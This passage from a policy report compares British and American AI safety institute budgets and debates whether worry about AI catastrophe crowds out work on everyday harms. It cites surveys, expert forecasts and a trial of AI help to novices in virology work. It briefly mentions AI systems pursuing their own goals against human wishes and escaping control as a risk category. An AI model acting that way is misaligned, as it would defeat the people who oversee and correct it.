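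Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to grant the money in a separate spending law. Obernolte thinks the centre will need "closer to $100 million a year". In June he proposed an amendment to authorise that amount, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer gives a different reason for the withdrawal, a House rule that kept bills of this kind from authorising more than $20 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", but did not name a sum.

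None of this has become law. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws usually continue the previous year's funding, so CAISI presumably still gets about $10 million a year. The Senate's 2027 bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which lists no separate funding for CAISI.

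Published comparisons of the two institutes differ widely because they use different pairs of numbers. The Indian Express sets AISI's £360 million total against one year of CAISI's budget. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, compares about £66 million with $10 million, which is fairer because both are yearly sums. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding without showing how it got there, but £66 million against $15 million gives that result. At the exchange rate in the New York Times article, about $1.33 to the pound, the ratios are:

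| AISI | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £360 million, total backing ($480 million) | $10 million, one year | 48 to 1 |
| £66 million, 2025/26 ($88 million) | $10 million, one year without the loan | 8.8 to 1 |
| £66 million, 2025/26 ($88 million) | $15 million, one year with half the loan | 5.9 to 1 |
| £60 million, 2026/27 ($80 million) | $15 million, one year with half the loan | 5.3 to 1 |

A reasonable estimate is that AISI's funding in 2026 is five to nine times CAISI's. The ratio of 48 is wrong as a yearly comparison. October's £120 million will widen the gap. If ministers spread it over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year in total, about 13 times CAISI's $10 million.

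The next table gathers the sums in one place. Only the yearly budgets can go straight into a comparison between countries.

| Purpose | Period | Amount | Kind of money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | Yearly budget, cash | DSIT |
| AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Yearly budget, cash | DSIT |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Yearly budget, cash | Roll Call |
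| CAISI | Two years | $10 million | Loan | Transformer |
| CAISI, House bill | 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Proposal, not law | Roll Call |
| CAISI, sponsor's estimate | Not stated | About $100 million a year | Estimate | FedScoop |
| AISI, total backing | Not stated | £360 million | Total, cash | The Indian Express |
| AISI, October addition | Not stated | £120 million | Total, cash | HM Treasury |
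| AI Biosecurity Lab | Not stated | £100 million | Total, cash | HM Treasury |
| Biological monitoring and countermeasures | Not stated | £65 million | Total, cash | HM Treasury |
| National Cyber Shield | Not stated | £60 million | Total, cash | HM Treasury |
| Centre for finding cyber weaknesses | Not stated | £70 million | Total, cash | HM Treasury |
| National Agentic Security Unit | Not stated | £40 million | Total, cash | Professional Security |
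| AI Biosecurity Lab | Not stated | Up to £200 million | Company credits and services | HM Treasury |

### Who pays for work on everyday harm

Ofcom, which is investigating X over Grok's images, funds its online safety work through yearly fees rather than money from the chancellor. Under the Online Safety Act, online services with revenue above a set threshold pay these fees, and Ofcom sets them to cover the cost of the work. The act also lets Ofcom recover from those companies what it spent preparing for the new rules.

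The government announced AISI's £120 million in a Budget, with quotations from ministers. Ofcom could hire more investigators in the same month and charge the industry for them without any announcement from the chancellor. The lack of a Budget line for Ofcom is therefore weak evidence that ministers neglect everyday harm. If ministers use their new power to write rules for standalone chatbots, Ofcom will have more work, and companies would probably pay for most of that too.

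Other regulators that deal with everyday harm from AI have different sources of money, but all of them have duties far wider than AI:

| Body | Work that touches AI | Who pays | What else the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (online safety) | Sexual images that people make with AI and share | Large online services, through fees | Terrorist content, fraud, age checks on pornography |
| Britain's data protection regulator | Personal data in AI systems, automated decisions | Mainly organisations that handle personal data, through a yearly fee | Data leaks, nuisance calls |
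| Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination by software | Taxpayers | All other discrimination |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Companion chatbots and children, false claims about AI products | Taxpayers, and companies that notify it of mergers | Competition cases, consumer fraud |

The total budgets of these four bodies would be a poor measure of spending on AI harm, because most of their work has nothing to do with AI. Any estimate of the AI share would depend partly on what officials chose to count. They could include all of Ofcom's investigation of X, or only the part about Grok's images. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots and children, which is clearly AI work. But an FTC case against a fraudster who used a cloned voice could count as either AI work or ordinary fraud enforcement.

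Congress sometimes gives agencies tasks on everyday harm without specifying an amount of money for them. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) describes one such instruction, which tells the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to brief Congress within 60 days on illegal robocalls that use AI-generated voices. The staff who prepare the briefing are paid from the agency's general budget, so the cost would not appear in a list of AI spending.

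Research grants are also hard to classify. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, according to a government text on the website UKPOL. That is more than six times AISI's planned budget for the same period, but it covers the whole AI sector, including the mathematics and engineering behind new models. Some of it may pay for studies of bias or of children's use of chatbots, and some will make AI more capable, so the total can't be counted as spending on either catastrophic risk or everyday harm.

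AISI's budget pays for research on everyday harm, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, as well as on catastrophic risk. DSIT's plan lists the institute's £60 million a year as a single line, so it doesn't show how much goes to each. Counting the whole budget as spending on catastrophic risk overstates that spending and leaves out the money spent on everyday harm.

Some of the October money would be useful even if AI posed no catastrophic risk. Better disease monitoring also helps against an ordinary flu pandemic, and a hospital with fewer software flaws is safer from criminals who don't use frontier models.

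### What the two kinds of spending buy

AISI and CAISI spend most of their money on finding out what AI models can do. Their staff try to get a model to explain how to make a weapon or break into a network, and they tell the developer what they found. The cost depends mainly on how many models they test, how thoroughly they test them, and how much they pay staff who could earn far more at AI companies. A few frontier developers release most of the models that matter, so a hundred specialists can cover a large part of the field.

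Enforcement costs depend on the number of companies and complaints. A regulator has to gather evidence, give the company a chance to reply and be ready to defend its decision in court. A single case can take most of a year, as Ofcom's investigation of X has. Unlike AISI, the regulator can then fine the company or order it to change its product.

Suppose a government gave £10 million each to AISI and Ofcom. AISI might find a way around the safeguards of several leading models, and if the developers fixed the weakness, every user would benefit at once. Ofcom might finish a few large cases, and other companies might change their products to avoid facing one themselves. Neither result would show that the other £10 million was wasted, and no one could tell from the two sums which harm the government considers worse.

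Public budgets also leave out what the law makes other people pay. California spends very little to enforce SB 243, its chatbot law, because companies pay to comply and injured users pay to sue. SB 53 likewise makes frontier developers pay for their own assessments of catastrophic risk. A table of public spending can make a government that prefers regulation to research look inactive, even if companies are spending hundreds of millions to comply.

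The comparison still has some value because a new testing institute cannot work without government money, and Britain has supplied much more of it than the United States has. For everyday harm, the size of a regulator's budget is less informative than whether it has enough staff for its AI cases and the technical skill to examine a model without relying on the company's account.

### Company credits and the Biosecurity Lab

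Companies are supposed to supply up to two thirds of the AI Biosecurity Lab's announced resources. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* adds their contributions to the government's £100 million for a total of "up to £300mn". OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power and model credits (prepaid use of its models), along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

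A pound of credit is worth less to the lab than a pound of cash. The lab can spend it only with the company that issued it, at prices the company sets, and cannot use it to pay a virologist or rent a building. The credits may also cost the company much less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity. The £100 million in cash is therefore the better measure of the lab's size.

The launch text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, describes the lab as an independent non-profit organisation. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It has no stated role in judging whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safe to release, and AISI still tests those models. The conflict of interest is therefore milder than if AISI took credits worth several times its yearly budget from the companies whose models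 it tests.

This is still a real conflict of interest, because the lab will research biological risks that advances in AI make possible. If its scientists found that a donor's model made a dangerous virus easier to engineer, they would have to decide whether to publish a finding that could embarrass a company their work depends on. The staff would know that the donor decides whether to renew the credits, so it could influence them without making a threat. The lab will also help Britain's medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs, a market in which its donors have a commercial interest.

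Ofcom also takes money from the companies it regulates, but the law compels them to pay, they pay in cash, and none of them can stop because it dislikes an investigation. The lab's donors give their credits voluntarily. The launch text does not say how long the credits will last, or whether a donor may see findings about its own models before publication.

The lab still has a good case for taking the credits. It needs the best models for its work on AI and biology, and buying the same usage at full price could use up its entire public grant. Two rival donors make it less dependent on either, and it also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that makes AI models for biology. But three of the four companies are American or have an American owner, and a promise of access is worth little if the White House can ask them to withhold models, as it reportedly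 did with AISI.

AISI has dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic, and according to The Indian Express he sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. The lab cannot resolve a conflict created by a donation by selling a stake, so it will need written rules on publication and on what happens if a donor withdraws. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities, but has not yet said whether the donors' employees may sit on it.

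## Does concern about catastrophe crowd out concern about everyday harm?

In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial). Many critics of the Bletchley summit said much the same. They argue that attention, money and skilled staff are limited, and that extinction warnings from famous scientists take a large share of all three because they are more dramatic than complaints about hiring software. AI companies may also welcome such warnings, since a danger from future systems requires few changes to the products they sell now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports a further argument, from the philosopher David Thorstad, that politicians use the distant threat to cover their failure to deal with present problems.

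One concern crowds out another when it takes something, such as attention, that the other would otherwise have had. Showing that catastrophe gets more attention than discrimination does not prove crowding out, because discrimination might have received no more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Concern about catastrophe could crowd out concern about everyday harm in public opinion, in the media or in institutions. People who read about extinction might worry less about bias, editors might drop a story about a welfare algorithm to make room for one about rogue AI, or a ministry might put its few specialists on biological weapons and have nobody left to study hiring software. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group against biased AI, made the institutional claim in October 2023 when she warned that resources and legislators' attention were at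 stake. A ministry can neglect discrimination even while voters worry about it as much as ever, so evidence about voters doesn't show whether she is right.

### Experiments on public opinion

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

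One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about harms that AI already causes, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all the texts would have the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be, though only the third experiment used all three measures.

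The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The P value is adjusted because a study with many tests (Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance) will produce some striking results by chance. Researchers usually treat an effect as real only if this value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
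| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
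| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it, but they did not reliably become less worried about present harms. In the first experiment they became slightly more worried. Only one of the ten results suggests distraction, a fall of 0.42 points in worry about present harms in the second experiment, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so an effect among British readers remains possible.

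In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. They expected both kinds of harm to have about equally serious impacts.

These experiments cannot show what happens inside a ministry. Participants could give both dangers the highest rating, but a minister has a limited number of specialists to divide between projects. The participants also saw five headlines once, whereas officials have heard warnings about extinction for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the debate about long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

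### What the public worries about most

Polling also suggests that fear of catastrophe has not displaced everyday concerns among the public. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about a list of 20 possible harms from AI in November and December 2025. It found that 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. TokenFeed, a site that summarises AI news, reports that a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. These figures count anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they measure how common each fear is but not how strong.

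How people rank their concerns about AI depends heavily on the list that pollsters offer. When the research group Clearer Thinking asked about 16 concerns, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest (Travis M., *What's scaring people about AI?*). In a Fox News poll of American voters, 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). In YouGov interviews in Britain, 32% of people brought up misuse such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% brought up ethics and fairness. Personal experience may be one reason people raise these concerns. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two thirds of British respondents said they had come across harms such as false information, fraud or deepfakes made with AI (ITI, *What does the public really think about AI?*, 2025).

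Public concern about AI grew quickly at about the time that warnings of extinction entered the news. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the spread of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 38% in December 2022, 52% by August 2023 and still 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT came into wide use during the rise, so the extinction warnings may have had little to do with it. But the warnings evidently did not stop people from worrying about AI in their own lives.

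Job loss, the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, is one of the slow changes that both framings of AI safety tend to leave out, so a government could balance catastrophic risk and everyday harm perfectly and still neglect what worries voters most. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a King's College London survey which found that most people in Britain also fear AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.

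### Early evidence from 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, made one of the first attempts to check whether concern about AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. He compared policies, Google searches, the social media followers of prominent critics, and grants to organisations that work on present harms. He also looked at whether fear of climate change had drawn attention away from problems such as air pollution.

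Grunewald built a statistical model of search data going back to January 2022. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. He could not distinguish most of the other effects from zero. He controlled for general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else drives both kinds of search. A lawsuit or a product launch could easily drive both, and Grunewald called the evidence weak.

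The grants are easier to interpret. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have settled much of the second grant before the statement. Grunewald cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as evidence against crowding out, because it covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as weak evidence for crowding out, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to catastrophe.

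His comparison covers only the first months after the warnings became prominent, and he acknowledged that he was closer to the people who worry about extinction. Still, it makes a sudden collapse of interest in everyday harm unlikely. It is little help in judging newspapers, because data on searches and followers show what readers looked for, not what editors chose to print. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines in which alarmist coverage of AI often took up existential themes, but the existence of such stories doesn't show that they replaced others.

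### The "visibility gap"

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that institutions did become distracted. Most of these researchers worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. In their view, the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among the G7 countries, put too much weight on technical safety and global catastrophe. They say this created a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the ones governments discussed.

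Researchers reviewed 167 papers on the harms of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, to show what governments were missing. They sorted the harms into 14 categories and noted whether each fell on individuals, society or the natural world. A large share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. The review covered only English-language papers, many of which had not been peer reviewed.

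The review shows that the neglected harms are real and that researchers had studied them in some depth. But it counts papers, not budgets, staff or hours of ministers' time, and it ends in 2023, so it can't show that officials diverted resources from work on bias. It also can't show what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. Sunak might have held no summit, rather than one on discrimination.

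In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) consider both studies and call the question contested. They think Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple version of the claim that concern about catastrophe makes individuals less concerned about everyday harm. They regard it as still open whether such concern affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

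### When an institution has to choose

Crowding out is most likely when resources are fixed, at least for a while. Before October 2026, British ministers planned to hold AISI's budget flat for four years. Under such a plan, adding a team on biological weapons means shrinking a team somewhere else. Specialists who know how to test a frontier model can be scarcer than money. Parliamentary time is also limited, but Britain's 2026 measures on sexual images and on rogue AI agents hardly competed for it, because they went into separate bills that ministers already meant to pass.

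The clearest candidates for crowding out are AISI's decision to rule out work on bias and the narrower scope of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Nobody lost anything by either decision if other bodies covered the subjects left out, and AISI may have had little work on bias to give up.

The two concerns can also help each other, mainly when total funding grows. Britain's AISI gets most of its money because of fears about frontier models, but some of its researchers study emotional dependence on chatbots. Without those fears, the institute and this research might not exist.

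Coalitions can have the same effect. California passed its frontier law and its chatbot law in the same 2025 session. In 2026 Connecticut passed a single 74-page law that covers chatbot safeguards, parental controls, employment decisions and whistleblower protection, according to the Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026). The whistleblower rules protect employees of frontier developers, so a legislator who cares only about children, or only about catastrophe, has a reason to vote for the whole package.

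Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the argument that concern about catastrophe distracts from everyday harm. He thought safety campaigners and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

### What American governments wrote and passed

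Counting official documents gives a rough idea of where institutions focus. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had classified them by the risks they cover. The table shows some of the results. One document can appear in several rows, and "in detail" means that the document sets out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

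| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 24 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 |
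| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

Catastrophe does not dominate these documents. Privacy and fraud come up more often than weapons, and AI behaviour that could lead to loss of control is one of the rarest subjects on the list. Discrimination comes up less often than weapons, but each gets detailed coverage in about 43% of the documents that mention it. Jobs, the public's biggest worry, get detailed coverage in seven of the 684 documents.

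The count has serious limits as a test of crowding out. It gives one total for six years, so it cannot show whether one subject rose as another fell. A bill that nobody debated counts as much as a presidential order. The collection leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, which already cover a lot of fraud and discrimination. The collection also ends before Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion, which brought much more attention to cyberattacks and loss of control.

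American states have lately paid more attention to everyday harm than to catastrophic risk. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14 of them. Over the same months, only Illinois passed a full frontier law, becoming the third state to do so, after California and New York.

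### Can everyday harm crowd out catastrophe?

The ratio of fourteen chatbot laws to one frontier law might suggest that concern about everyday harm crowds out concern about catastrophe. A student research team at the University of Florida found that states in 2025 mostly regulated their own use of AI and harms that were "easy to see and enforce", according to AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington. A biological attack that has not happened is not easy to see, and rules against it are not easy to enforce. The White House may also have steered states toward chatbot bills, because Trump's campaign against state AI laws spared child safety and so made a chatbot bill a safer choice than a frontier bill.

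The number of laws is a poor guide here, though. A frontier law in one large state applies to most of the companies that matter, and they are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and argued that a few large states can set a national standard. A fourth frontier law would therefore add less protection than a fifteenth chatbot law would, because the chatbot law would cover residents of a state that had no such protection.

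Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is better evidence that concern about everyday harm can crowd out concern about catastrophe, because he could at least defend the veto by pointing to the bills he had just signed on known, specific risks. But SB 53 followed a year later, so the effect was a delay and a weaker law. The US AI Safety Institute may have suffered in a similar way, if Dean Ball was right that people who disliked work on bias came to distrust everything called "AI safety".

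State efforts to prevent rights harms have fared much worse than state efforts on chatbot safety. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. Colorado's 2024 law, the leading one, would have required companies to assess the impact of systems used for decisions such as hiring, and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires notice and disclosure. The retreat had already started in 2025, when no state passed a similarly broad law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*.

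State legislators are still pursuing the idea. In 2026, New York's Senate passed a bill modelled on Colorado's original law. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. As of mid-September, Newsom had not decided whether to sign it.

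Fear of catastrophe does not seem to have caused Colorado's retreat. Engine attributes it to sustained legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the US Justice Department joined and a court order that paused enforcement. According to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law*, Governor Jared Polis had worried from the start that the law would hamper innovation. Legislators still found time in the same session to address everyday harm, restricting the use of AI in mental health therapy and barring health insurers from refusing cover based solely on AI-generated group data.

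## How can a government compare a rare catastrophe with frequent smaller harms?

Officials have long had to weigh rare dangers against common ones, such as when they choose between flood defences and safer roads. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 500 people, its expected loss is five deaths a year. A road junction where five people die every year has the same expected loss, even though there is no flood in most years.

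To compare lives saved with money spent, officials use the value of a statistical life, the amount they are willing to spend to prevent one death. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, not on what any particular person is worth. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

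Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies mostly estimate the value of preventing a death from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Other officials use much lower values. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides which treatments are worth buying, recommends a limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life, or at most £1.2 million for a patient with 40 healthy years ahead. A fair comparison of two programmes has to use the same value for both.

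A government also has to compare the harm that each programme would prevent. The size of the underlying risk is a poor guide to this, because the government may be able to do much more about a small risk than about a large one.

### Two invented programmes

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. All the numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot safety programme would prevent 200 everyday deaths a year. A biosecurity programme would cut by a tenth the risk of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. In an average year, the biosecurity programme prevents this many deaths:

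yearly probability of the attack × 0.1 × 1,000,000

The programmes tie if the attack has a yearly probability of 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

| Yearly probability of the attack | Expected deaths a year with no programme | Deaths prevented by the biosecurity programme | Deaths prevented by the chatbot programme | Which prevents more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 200 | Chatbot programme, by 20 to 1 |
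| 0.2% | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | Neither |
| 2% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 | Biosecurity programme, by 10 to 1 |

Ranking the risks by size could badly mislead the government. When the two programmes tie, the attack has an expected loss of 2,000 deaths a year. If chatbots contributed to 400 deaths a year, the attack would look five times as important, even though each programme would save 200 people a year. If the biosecurity programme cut the risk of an attack by only 1%, it would save 20 people a year, while the chatbot programme would still save 200.

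At $10 million a life, preventing 200 deaths a year is worth $2 billion a year. If each programme cost $500 million a year, both would be worth funding, and the government would have to choose between them only if its budget could not cover both.

The government would also find it much harder to check whether the biosecurity programme had worked. If the yearly probability of an attack is 0.2%, there is a 94% chance of no attack in 30 years even if the government does nothing. Three decades without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence of success. Over the same period the chatbot programme should prevent 6,000 deaths. Statisticians could look for that effect, although they would have to separate it from other influences on the suicide rate.

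### What 272 experts believe

For road deaths, officials can take probabilities from past records. For an AI catastrophe they have to rely largely on expert judgement.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts in 37 countries. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks over the following five years.

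For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. This threshold is much higher than the one in California's law, under which an event that killed 51 people could count as a catastrophe. The same event would rate only as "substantial" on the experts' scale.

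The experts made these estimates twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, then assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With no new effort, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With those efforts, five stayed above 10%. The table shows those five and two others.

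| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years, no new effort | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | Above 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Above 10% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

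The difference between the two columns is an estimate of how much harm could be prevented, so it is more useful for policy than either column alone. The experts thought reasonable effort would cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by more than two fifths. But each expert had to imagine what that effort would involve, and nobody estimated its cost. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is based on perceived danger and does not weigh costs against benefits.

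These figures are not death rates, so a government cannot use them to calculate how many lives a programme would save. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. If the government in the invented example took that as the yearly probability of its attack, the biosecurity programme would appear to save 4,600 lives a year, 23 times as many as the chatbot programme. But an expert could expect a catastrophe in which nobody died, such as a $100 billion loss or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Losses might also reach the money threshold without any single disaster. In pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. If an expert added the years together, a harm that cost $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years.

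A government also cannot add up the percentages for different risks, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe might cause another. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability.

In the study's estimates, all 24 risks, including discrimination and toxic content, had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigation. This may mean that everyday harms can add up to a catastrophe, in which case the two are less distinct than most policies assume. It may also mean that people who have to divide 100 points among five categories tend to leave a few for the last one, catastrophe. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

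### Who counts as an expert?

The people who answered were probably more worried about AI than experts in general, because people who think AI is dangerous have more reason to spend time on a survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues found them through a database of specialists, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and recommendations, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

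Participants then chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks and only 34 rated environmental harm. Someone who has spent years on bioweapons knows more about them than a generalist does, but may also have chosen the subject because it alarmed them. Almost four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America.

Forecasters with a record of accurate predictions tend to give much lower probabilities for extreme events than subject specialists do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Those estimates are not directly comparable, since one of the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The team also found that its results were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting websites. That is reasonable agreement for an uncertain subject, but in the invented example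 a factor of ten is enough to turn a tie into a large difference.

Most of the panel's members expected substantial harm from AI. Their sharpest disagreement was over how likely a catastrophe was, especially from risks with no history, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. The evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have neither detailed accounts of how loss of control would happen nor estimates of how uncertain they should be, and that nobody can reliably say at what point a model becomes dangerous enough to justify compulsory safeguards. Two well-informed people can therefore read the same test results and arrive at very different probabilities of catastrophe.

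### A laboratory test of one step towards a weapon

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

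The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to distinguish from chance. AI did help people get further through the individual steps, and they did somewhat better at growing cells. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

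So few people succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also used models from the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they were not trying to hurt anyone.

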